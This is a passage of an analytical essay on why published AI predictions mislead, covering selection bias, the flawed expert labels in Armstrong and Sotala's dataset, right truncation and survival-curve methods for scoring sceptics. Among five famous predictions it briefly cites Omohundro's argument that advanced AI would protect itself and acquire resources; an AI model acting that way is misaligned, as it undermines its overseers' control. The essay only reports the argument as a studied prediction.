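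The largest difference is the least reliable. It depends on a median of 2062 for statements by people who were neither researchers nor futurists, but elsewhere on the same page AI Impacts gives a median of 2101 for this group's statements since 2000, based on six people. The comparison uses the medians since 2000 for the other groups. Using that median here too would make the survey date 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and the four differences would average zero. The table is therefore only weak evidence that volunteered predictions give earlier dates than survey answers.

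The Forecasting Research Institute found a much starker contrast in 2025 between its panel and the public claims of AI company leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and Elon Musk had endorsed a post claiming that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. But this contrast can't show how much of the gap comes from some people speaking while others stay silent. Company leaders also differ from the panel in what they know and stand to gain, and the Institute chose which of their statements to quote.

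A survey that better represents a group's opinions may not predict AI progress more accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Only 23% of the panel's experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030. Todd reported that models had reached 94% on it by September 2026.

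### The 1972 survey

Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism comes largely from statements they volunteered. AI Impacts' cleaned version of the dataset has six such statements from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only one time in 64.

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gives a different picture (Michie 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually 30 to 40. Respondents seem to have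 had only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

Grace counted 63 respondents to this question and only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original dataset. She argues that if the two groups disagree, the people who made the famous predictions are the outliers.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives very little detail about how the poll worked, and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Also, many of the famous statements date from the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers may have become more cautious by 1972.

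Muehlhauser looked for doubters in those earlier years. He found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, and suggested that sceptical researchers may have been less motivated to write about it. He found one clear doubter among AI scientists, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" but did not give a date.

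A 1961 panel discussion shows how such doubts can fail to become predictions. Marvin Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Pierce then said that he did not know what was going to happen, so someone collecting predictions could record only Minsky's.

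People who took human-level AI seriously also sometimes had reasons to keep quiet. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and participants said it was too early to speculate about how their research would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. Such silence would hide predictions of early dates, which is the opposite of the bias AI Impacts expects.

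### Which doubts get published?

AI Impacts studied arrival dates, so its estimate of less than a decade can't be applied directly to negative predictions. Most of the mechanisms it describes suggest that people publish fewer negative predictions than their private doubts would warrant, and that collectors then miss some of the published ones. That leaves fewer predictions to score, but it biases the failure rate only if people publish wrong doubts at a different rate than right ones.

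Published predictions could overstate how often doubters were wrong if people with bold doubts publish more often than people with mild ones. Suppose 100 people doubt that AI will soon be able to do some task. Twenty say it will take at least 30 years, and 80 say only that it will take at least two. AI manages it after ten years, so 20% of the doubters were wrong. If half of the bold doubters publish their view but only one in 20 of the mild ones does, ten of the 14 published predictions, or 71%, are wrong. If AI instead takes 40 years, both groups are right, and the difference in how often they publish has no effect on the failure rate.

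Some evidence suggests that moderate views are common. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and a 15% chance that it would matter no more than something like the VCR. The remaining 53% falls in between. But the Institute did not report which of these experts had published their views, so the idea that moderate experts publish theirs less often is still a guess.

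A doubter with an audience can also prompt others to speak. In 2022 Gary Marcus challenged Musk to a bet on whether AI would match human abilities by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and that other experts then offered support until the pool reached $500,000. Those experts may have had the same doubts for years, but someone collecting wagers a week earlier would not have found those doubts.

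Mild doubts can be right without anyone noticing. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. Anyone who privately expected otherwise was right but has no entry. Four of the Ledger's five settled forecasts were wrong, so someone who had denied all five would have been right four times. This doesn't show how reliable sceptics are, because the Ledger selects high-profile predictions and sceptics may choose to deny other claims.

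A survey could test whether people with bolder doubts about AI publish them more often. Researchers would ask people what they expect AI to be unable to do by certain dates, and whether they have ever said so in public. Comparing those who have with those who haven't would show whose doubts are missing from the public record.

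## What did the systematic collections of AI predictions contain, and how sound were they?

Much of the evidence about who publishes predictions comes from the MIRI dataset, still the best-known systematic collection of AI predictions. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, paid for the work, and Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

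The paper describes the search as systematic but gives no search terms, list of sources or stopping rule. The sampling frame is therefore undocumented, and readers can't tell from the paper which predictions had little or no chance of being found.

### Turning statements into dates

The 95 predictions came in many forms. Some gave a range of years and some a probability, and a few were about machines slightly below human level or far above it. Armstrong went through the list and reduced each prediction to a single year, using these rules:

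- If the prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If it gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If it summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If it was only about partial AI or superintelligent AI, he took the date as it stood. The list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers.
- If the wording was unclear, as in "within thirty years", he read extracts from the source and made a judgement.

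The way someone interprets unclear wording can greatly change the date they assign to a prediction. For example, a 2010 prediction that AI would arrive within forty years could be dated 2050, if forty years is treated as a deadline, or 2030, the midpoint of the range from 2010 to 2050.

The rule about expert opinions gives a whole survey the same weight as one person's remark. The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists appears to have counted as a single prediction. If each respondent's answer had counted separately, the poll's answers would have far outnumbered all the other predictions from before 1980.

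Armstrong published the data in two versions, one with his dates and one without. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged readers to decide on their criteria first and then produce their own dates from the second version. He also disclosed that the list included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he had counted as non-expert and no longer stood by.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

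The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven predictions were for years after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well, since people with real insight into the question should agree more.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

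Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the other belief, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two groups looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded there was no sign that expertise helped. They found the same pattern among predictions that had already failed.

### The missing expert column

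The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Other columns recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these was "expert authority", and it applied to exactly 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala suggested that this column had been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

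"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. AI researchers who backed their predictions with models or arguments, such as Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, were therefore counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported Minsky's disputed "three to eight years", was counted as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made several predictions and justified them in different ways.

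The labels tracked expertise to some degree. Grace saw only about ten that were obviously doubtful as a guide to expertise, though she thought another 30 entries were dubious for other reasons. But mixing experts into both groups makes the groups' predictions look more alike than they should, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predictions were similar.

Armstrong then compared four groups, sorted by what people actually did. He used a slightly wider window of 10 to 25 years.

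| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists now look similar, and quite different from everyone else. But the groups are tiny, and the 13% for "others" is probably one person out of eight. The table no longer supports the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't show which group predicts better.

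The original comparison would have been weak even with the right labels. With groups of 62 and 33, the difference between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a real gap of 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Counting some people several times makes the true margin even wider.

Grace could find the error only because the data were public, and it still took almost four years. In the meantime, the same authors and a colleague repeated the claim in a 2014 paper. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) quoted a passage that mentioned the claim. He cut the words about experts and novices from the quotation in July 2016, two months after Grace's post. Any scorecard that compares sceptics with enthusiasts depends on a similar column of labels, and readers can check it only if the compiler publishes each person's label and the reason for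 it.

### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset, which shrank from 95 entries to 65. AI Impacts removed:

- summaries of large surveys that had been entered as single predictions
- entries that repeated the same data from different sources
- repeated predictions by one person less than ten years apart
- entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, if the bias could not be corrected
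- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, so it must have deleted more than 30. The deleted entries are kept on a separate sheet of the spreadsheet, most with an explanation. This is good practice because a reader who disagrees with a deletion can put the entry back.

Keeping repeated predictions gives someone who states the same date in five interviews five times the influence of someone who states a date once. Removing the repeats brings the dataset closer to counting people, although anyone who made predictions in both 1988 and 1999 would still count twice. Removing them is reasonable for studying how views change over time, but it could be a mistake for a scorecard meant to show how often public claims are right.

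AI Impacts also reread the statements, recording the earliest likely year and the latest unlikely year for each rather than a single date. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. Someone who says AI will not exist in 2050 gets 2050 as the latest unlikely year and no earliest likely year. But the method also records anyone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000, even if they expect it in twenty years.

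| Version of the dataset | Mean year | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original entries | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's dates, cleaned entries | 2046 | 2030 |
| Earliest likely year, cleaned entries | 2067 | 2037 |
| Latest unlikely year, cleaned entries | 2067 | 2033 |

How the predictions were interpreted affected the median date more than duplicates and other bad entries did. Deleting those entries, almost a third of the dataset, moved the mean by six years but did not change the median. Reinterpreting the statements moved the median by three to seven years.

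The means are close to useless, as AI Impacts itself says, because a few extreme predictions dominate them. One prediction from 2012 was that AI would arrive in 3012, and in a list of 65, a single entry like that makes the mean about 15 years later.

It's reassuring that cleaning the data didn't change the median much. But both versions depend largely on the same search, so their agreement is weak evidence about predictions that Wang and Potter didn't find.

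### Who the 65 forecasters were

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by where they came from:

- 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971.
- 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s.
- 23 came from the interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- The rest were "other".

Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the last group, which would bring the total to 75. That must be a mistake for 19, since he says that there are 65 predictions and that the first three groups make up about 70% of them. Those three groups contain 46 predictions, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. The page still had the wrong number in July 2026.

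The futurists discussed topics such as the technological singularity on mailing lists like Extropy Chat and SL4, or were in regular contact with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But Kruel asked them all roughly the same questions within about a year, so this part of the dataset is more like a small survey than a collection of statements people volunteered.

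The searchers' social circle may explain much of this. MIRI had hired them, and it had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists and often wrote on Extropy Chat. People working with MIRI could easily find predictions from these circles. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another network, such as the machine learning community, might have found a fairly different set.

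A search like this can distort a collection badly even if nobody chooses predictions for their content. Suppose 50 futurists and 500 machine learning researchers have each published a date for human-level AI. If the searchers find half of the futurists' predictions but only one in 50 of the researchers', they collect 25 predictions by futurists and 10 by researchers. Futurists then make up 71% of the collection, though they are only 9% of the people who published dates. If futurists expect human-level AI sooner than researchers do, the collection's median date will be too early.

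Nobody knows how many predictions the search missed. While reading histories of AI, Muehlhauser came across several that qualified but weren't in the dataset, and he suspected there were many more. If he had also counted the qualifying predictions he came across that were in the dataset, the two counts would have allowed a rough estimate. For example, if 15 of 20 were in the dataset, the search probably caught about three quarters of the predictions in that kind of source.

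He also found that the searchers had compiled much of the dataset without access to primary sources, and that secondary sources on this topic often differed from the primary ones. Some of the 65 dates may therefore be wrong for the same reasons as the famous quotations.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The claim that AI is always 15 to 25 years away has held up better than the claim about experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites Armstrong and Sotala for it but warns that their dataset was limited. After correcting the expert groups, Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

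Even if the preference for those dates is real, it may not be permanent. To show that people say "twenty years" whenever you ask them, you need plenty of predictions from different decades, but the dataset has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. More than a third of the cleaned version comes from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

When so many people make predictions at about the same time, a shared belief about the date AI will arrive looks the same as a habit of saying "twenty years". The median date in the dataset is 2030, under Armstrong's reading, so someone who gave that date in 2011 was predicting AI in 19 years, well inside the window. If everyone interviewed that year had sound reasons to expect AI in around 2030, their predictions would form a large cluster about 20 years ahead. Earlier predictions can help separate the two explanations,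 because people in 1991 who expected AI in around 2030 would have said "forty years" rather than "twenty".

AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that the predicted dates were a similar number of years away. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until the predicted date was only 0.13. This fits the idea that predicted dates keep getting later as time passes, but AI Impacts pointed out that the similarity is not surprising, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

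Muehlhauser thought a milder version of the idea was plausible. When people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years may feel like the earliest reasonable guess, and anything over fifty may feel overconfident. Most guesses would then fall between ten and fifty years ahead, no matter which decade they were made in. He suggested testing this on other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers, if enough old forecasts of them exist.

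### Five famous predictions

Two years after their first paper, Armstrong and Sotala took a very different approach. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions in depth, choosing them because they were famous:

- the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field
- Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI research
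- John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese without understanding anything
- Ray Kurzweil's predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals.

Five famous cases can show how a prediction goes wrong and can refute general claims, but like any list of famous quotations, they can't show how often AI predictions fail. The Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts of their day, had practical experience with computers and wrote a careful, detailed plan. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing, and his tone was hostile. Any sensible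 observer would have trusted the organisers, but Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth about the next few decades. This pair is enough to show that credentials and careful argument don't guarantee the better prediction, but it doesn't show how often outsiders beat experts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong.

Their evidence is weaker for "the general overconfidence of experts", which they list among the paper's lessons. A prediction can become famous because it was overconfident, so a set of famous predictions will tend to include many overconfident ones. Their other evidence was the analysis of the 95 dates, including the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts.

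When a compiler has to extract predictions from an argument, choosing which ones to extract is also part of the sampling. Searle's argument, for example, contains no prediction. He allowed that a machine might do everything a person does and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless drew three testable predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One was that the AI methods of the time, which manipulated symbols according to rules, would not succeed because the programs didn't understand what the symbols meant. They judged two of the three correct and the third too early to call. A less sympathetic reader could have drawn three other predictions from the same article and given Searle a worse score.

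The study of Kurzweil is the most useful of the five as a model for a scorecard. Armstrong and colleagues chose the book for its fame, but they aimed to cover everything it predicted for 2009. They divided these predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Most volunteers didn't finish; one judged all 172 statements, while others judged as few as ten. But each worked in a random order, so even those who stopped early judged a random sample of the whole. If they had all started at the beginning of the book, the early predictions would have dominated the result.

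The volunteers made 531 assessments. They marked 228 (43%) as true or weakly true and 245 (46%) as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the other 58. They were somewhat lenient about dates, counting a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong and colleagues considered the score impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific.

Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned had credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. These success rates, 94% and 86%, are about twice what the volunteers found. Much of the gap must come from more generous marking, but the assessors also counted a different number of predictions in each of the three assessments. An assessor can raise the success rate without misjudging any prediction by splitting a successful paragraph into five predictions and counting a failed paragraph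 as one.

### The 1,300 predictions

AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015) reported about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, but most of them are answers to one poll.

| Source | Predictions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One informal online poll | 888 | 68% |
| Nine other surveys | about 350 | 27% |
| Individual statements | 65 | 5% |

AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes the 2007 poll as one in which "a guy with a blog polls his readers". AI Impacts lists the participants' field as "Futurism?". The 65 individual statements are the cleaned MIRI dataset, which includes Kruel's interviews.

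AI Impacts gave this breakdown alongside the total and never treated the 1,300 as a single sample. But in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) mention "around 1,300 public predictions", ranging from individual statements to larger surveys, without saying that two thirds come from one blog's readers. They also date the count to 2018, although AI Impacts made it in 2015.

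If anyone pooled the 1,300 predictions, the median would mostly depend on what 888 of the blog's readers thought in 2007, and the 65 individual statements would have little effect on it. A collection of 65 predictions from varied sources would be more informative than the pooled collection, but even these 65 are not very varied.

The collection also contains no predictions made after 2015, according to an AI Impacts (2015) page last updated in 2023. It therefore leaves out all predictions made since language models became widely used, the period most current scorecards cover.

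No broader collection seems to have taken its place. The 2026 review of forecasting methods still relied on Armstrong and Sotala for its claim about the 15-to-25-year pattern. Most newer lists are selective by design, like Keenable's missed deadlines, or cover one publisher's forecasts, like the State of AI Report. jessicata compiled the list in *2025 in ai predictions* by hand for LessWrong readers. One reader found it much more interesting than the predictions on Manifold, a prediction market, and thought the selection might be the reason. Picking interesting predictions makes a list better to read, but there is no reason to expect them to be right as often as dull ones.

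### What the collections leave out about sceptics

These collections are also a poor source for judging people who say what AI can't do. Armstrong and Sotala counted such statements as predictions because a claim that something is impossible rules out some futures. They sorted predictions about AI into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field. They put arguments that AI is impossible in the last type, along with claims such as the physicist David Deutsch's that nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

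Their analysis then used only the 95 predictions with dates for human-level AI. It excluded the other 162 of the 257, including any statement that AI would never arrive, which could not be reduced to a year. AI Impacts' second date, the latest year by which AI is unlikely, can record "not before 2050" but not "never".

Most negative predictions today are about specific abilities, such as planning, writing a good novel or doing original mathematics. The cleaned dataset excludes these too, because AI Impacts removed entries that weren't about general AI. A predicted date for human-level AI is a poor substitute. Suppose two people in 2012 both expected human-level AI in 2060, but one thought computers would hold fluent conversations by 2025 and the other thought this was impossible before 2055. The dataset would contain two identical predictions, although only the second person was badly wrong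 about language.

Surveys have asked about specific tasks. In 2019, for example, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2034, compared with 2059 in a similar survey three years earlier. But the surveyors chose the questions, so the answers can't show how often sceptics were right in the claims they chose to make publicly. A compiler who wants to know that will have to collect those claims, perhaps starting with the 162 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala set aside.

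## Why do predictions that have already resolved differ from the rest?

Even if someone collected every AI capability prediction, with no bias towards famous people or memorable blunders, the scorecard could still mislead. They could score only the predictions that have resolved, and some kinds resolve much sooner than others.

Armstrong and Sotala faced this problem when they looked at failed predictions of human-level AI. By 2012, the dates in 15 of their 95 predictions had passed. They graphed how many years away each of the 15 had placed AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

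Grace later found that the expert and non-expert labels were wrong, but this matters little here because the two groups together contain all 95 predictions. The small number of failures is a bigger weakness. If a third of the 15 failures fell in some range of years, the margin of error on that share would be about 24 percentage points, so the graphs could look alike by chance. Some resemblance is also likely because the 15 are among the 95.

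### Short predictions fail first

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects the inference because predictions of early dates fail before predictions of late ones, a problem that would remain even with a large and perfect dataset.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict that AI will arrive in 10 years, ten say 20 years and ten say 30. By the end of 2010, AI has not arrived.

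| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed in 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 |
| 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 |

The 90 predictions were split evenly among ten-year, twenty-year and thirty-year forecasts. Sixty have failed: 30 ten-year predictions, 20 twenty-year predictions and 10 thirty-year predictions. Someone who saw only the failures would think that half of all forecasters had expected AI within ten years, when only a third had.

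The failure rate is misleading too. Every resolved prediction has failed, so the rate so far is 100%, but if AI arrives in 2019, the 30 open predictions will all come true and the final rate will be 67%. Real scorecards have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's 80% miss rate would fall to 33% if its seven open forecasts all came true.

Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that a case enters the data only if its event has already happened. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of measuring the time from first symptoms to death using data only on people who have died. Early in an epidemic, this makes the disease seem to kill faster than it does. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that exponential growth makes the bias worse, because more of the cases are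 recent, and only the shortest of the recent cases have ended.

Growth in the number of AI predictions has the same effect. If the number in the example doubles each decade, from 30 in 1980 to 120 in 2000, the failures split 7:3:1, and ten-year predictions make up 64% of them instead of half.

The bias would almost disappear if the three groups of predictions were a century apart, because all the older predictions would have resolved before anyone made the newer ones. In the MIRI dataset, however, AI Impacts found that the typical prediction was for about twenty years ahead and the typical gap between predictions was also about twenty years.

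### What a match would imply

AI Impacts drew a surprising corollary. If failed predictions look just like the whole collection, recent predictions must be different from older ones.

In the example, the predictions from 1980 to 2000 split evenly and the failures split 3:2:1. For the whole collection to match the failures, people in 2010 would have to add, for instance, 60 ten-year predictions, 30 twenty-year ones and no thirty-year ones. The totals would then be 90, 60 and 30, which is 3:2:1. Forecasters in 2010 would therefore be predicting much shorter waits than their predecessors did, so a real match would be a sign that predictions had changed. Armstrong and Sotala, however, took the match as a sign that nothing had changed.

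That would be good news about recent predictions if the old ones were bad. But when AI Impacts directly compared statements from before and after 2000, the share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right that recent forecasters think much like earlier ones, even though the failed predictions could not establish this.

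Even that similarity is only weak evidence of poor judgement. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always expect it to be the same number of years away, and so would have given the same answer in 1990 and 2010 without ignoring any evidence.

### Early surprises

When a prediction has a deadline, one outcome can become known much earlier than the other. If someone predicts that AI will not do a task by the end of 2030, AI could do it in 2026 and show that the prediction was wrong, but nobody can confirm that it was right until 2031.

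In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen by its deadline. Once all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities matched how often the events happened. Before then, the same probabilities looked too low, because the data already included events that had happened early but not events that would never happen.

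Lehmann then looked at 2,018 questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, and the event had happened in all of them. Including these 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

The distortion was small because the 35 questions were less than 2% of the total. Early surprises could be a much larger share of a scorecard about AI, because many of its deadlines are years away. For example, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did not expect AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and a compiler can already count that as an error. If they also wrongly expected some other achievement by 2030, the compiler can't count that error until the deadline passes.

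Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same fault in tests of how well AI models forecast. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test as resolved, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way.

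Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. Lehmann's similar rule excludes any forecast whose deadline is still in the future, even if the event has already happened. If a prediction for 2030 has already failed, a scorecard following this rule would not count it in the failure rate until 2031. The compiler can report the failure separately to avoid hiding it.

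### "Never" and "some day"

This rule cannot help with undated predictions, because they have no deadline to wait for. Some can only be proved false and others can only be proved true, and the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this logical difference. As Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it. "AI will never write a great novel" is the same kind of claim. "AI will write a great novel some day" is the opposite kind, like "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would prove but no failed search can refute.

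| Prediction | When it can prove right | When it can prove wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never do it | never | as soon as AI does it |
| AI will not do it by 2030 | at the end of 2030 | as soon as AI does it |
| AI will do it some day | as soon as AI does it | never |
| AI will do it by 2030 | as soon as AI does it | at the end of 2030 |

Some limits on what computers can do have been proved. Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But few sceptics' claims about what AI can't do come with a proof.

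Suppose sceptics publish 100 undated claims that AI cannot do something, and within three years AI does 40 of those things. A complete list of the resolved predictions has 40 entries, all failures. The cohort, meaning all the predictions made in the same period, has 40 refuted claims and 60 that still stand. A success has no chance of getting onto the list, so r in the selection formula is infinite and the listed failure rate is 100%, as it would be if AI had done only one of the 100 things.

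Now suppose an enthusiast replied to each of these claims that AI would do the task some day. On the same 40 achievements, the enthusiast would score 100% and the sceptics 0%. They would get the same scores however slowly AI progressed, as long as it managed at least one task.

It would also be wrong to count the 60 surviving claims as successes, because the sceptics' success rate would be 60% after three years and could later fall but never rise. "Never" is a bolder claim than "not by 2030", and it is fair to hold sceptics to it, but all anyone can say after three years is that 40 of the 100 claims have failed.

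A failure rate that mixes dated and undated predictions depends partly on how many of each there are. Suppose a sceptic makes 100 claims with a three-year deadline and 100 with no deadline, and AI refutes 40 from each group within three years. The other 60 dated claims count as successes, while the other 60 undated claims remain unresolved. Of the 140 resolved predictions, 80 failed, or 57%. If the sceptic had put deadlines on only 50 of the 200 claims and AI refuted the same share of each group, 80 of 110 would have failed, or 73%. The sceptic's foresight is the same in both cases, so a scorecard should report dated and undated predictions separately.

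### Following whole cohorts

Compilers can avoid these problems by choosing predictions according to when people made them and reporting what has happened to all of them, including those still open. Brooks is doing this with the predictions he published in January 2018, which he promised to track for 32 years. In January 2026, he reported that 19 were still open, five of which he had labelled "not in my lifetime".

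Brooks also marked seven predictions before their dates, which ranged from 2026 to 2028. He had earlier marked a "not in my lifetime" prediction about the hyperloop, a proposed form of high-speed travel through tubes, when the last hyperloop company went out of business. Marking predictions early lets negative ones count as successes sooner, which can partly offset the tendency of failures to show up first. But an early mark is itself a forecast, so it is best to list early marks separately.

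Groups of predictions made in different years can be compared fairly only at the same age. Suppose that each year, advances in AI disprove 20% of the sceptical claims still standing. After one year, 20% of the original claims will have been disproved, and after four years, 59%. A sceptic who made predictions four years ago will therefore appear to have about three times the failure rate of an equally good sceptic who made them last year.

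*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) had to account for age in its study of 60 tests of language models. A test is saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Multilingual tests were saturated less often than English-only ones, but they were also younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. The paper concluded that age explained most of the difference. This may overstate the effect of age, since 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Comparing predictions at the same age avoids having to estimate how much age matters.

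### Survival curves

A compiler who compares cohorts only at three years old can't use predictions from the past three years. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because patients join a study at different times and many are still alive when it ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, for cancer research. The estimate counts each patient for as long as researchers have followed them. Patients who were still alive when last followed are called censored, because researchers know only that they lived at least that long.

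A prediction "dies" when it is refuted. Suppose someone compiling predictions checks 100 undated negative ones at the end of 2026. Sceptics made 50 of them at the start of 2024, 30 at the start of 2025 and 20 at the start of 2026.

| Year after prediction | Standing at start of year | Refuted during year | Share surviving the year | Share surviving since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
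| Second | 64 | 16 | 75% | 60% |
| Third | 30 | 6 | 80% | 48% |

AI refutes 20 of the 100 predictions in their first year. Another 16 are unrefuted but date from 2026, so they drop out of the count because they have not reached their second year. AI refutes 16 of the remaining 64 in their second year. Another 18 unrefuted predictions date from 2025 and drop out because they have not reached their third year. AI refutes six of the remaining 30 in their third year.

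To get the last column, multiply the share that had survived so far by the share that survived the latest year: 80% × 75% is 60%, and 60% × 80% is 48%. As a formula,

**Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)**

where S is the share surviving since the start, n is the number standing at the start of year j and d is the number refuted during it. The table groups refutations by year to keep things simple, but a full analysis would recalculate the share at the date of every refutation.

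AI refutes an estimated 52% of such predictions within three years. Counting only resolved predictions would give a failure rate of 100%, or 42 out of 42. Dividing the 42 failures by all 100 predictions gives 42%, which is too low because half of the predictions are less than three years old. If all 100 were three years old, each would have been followed for the full period, and the estimate would equal the share that had failed.

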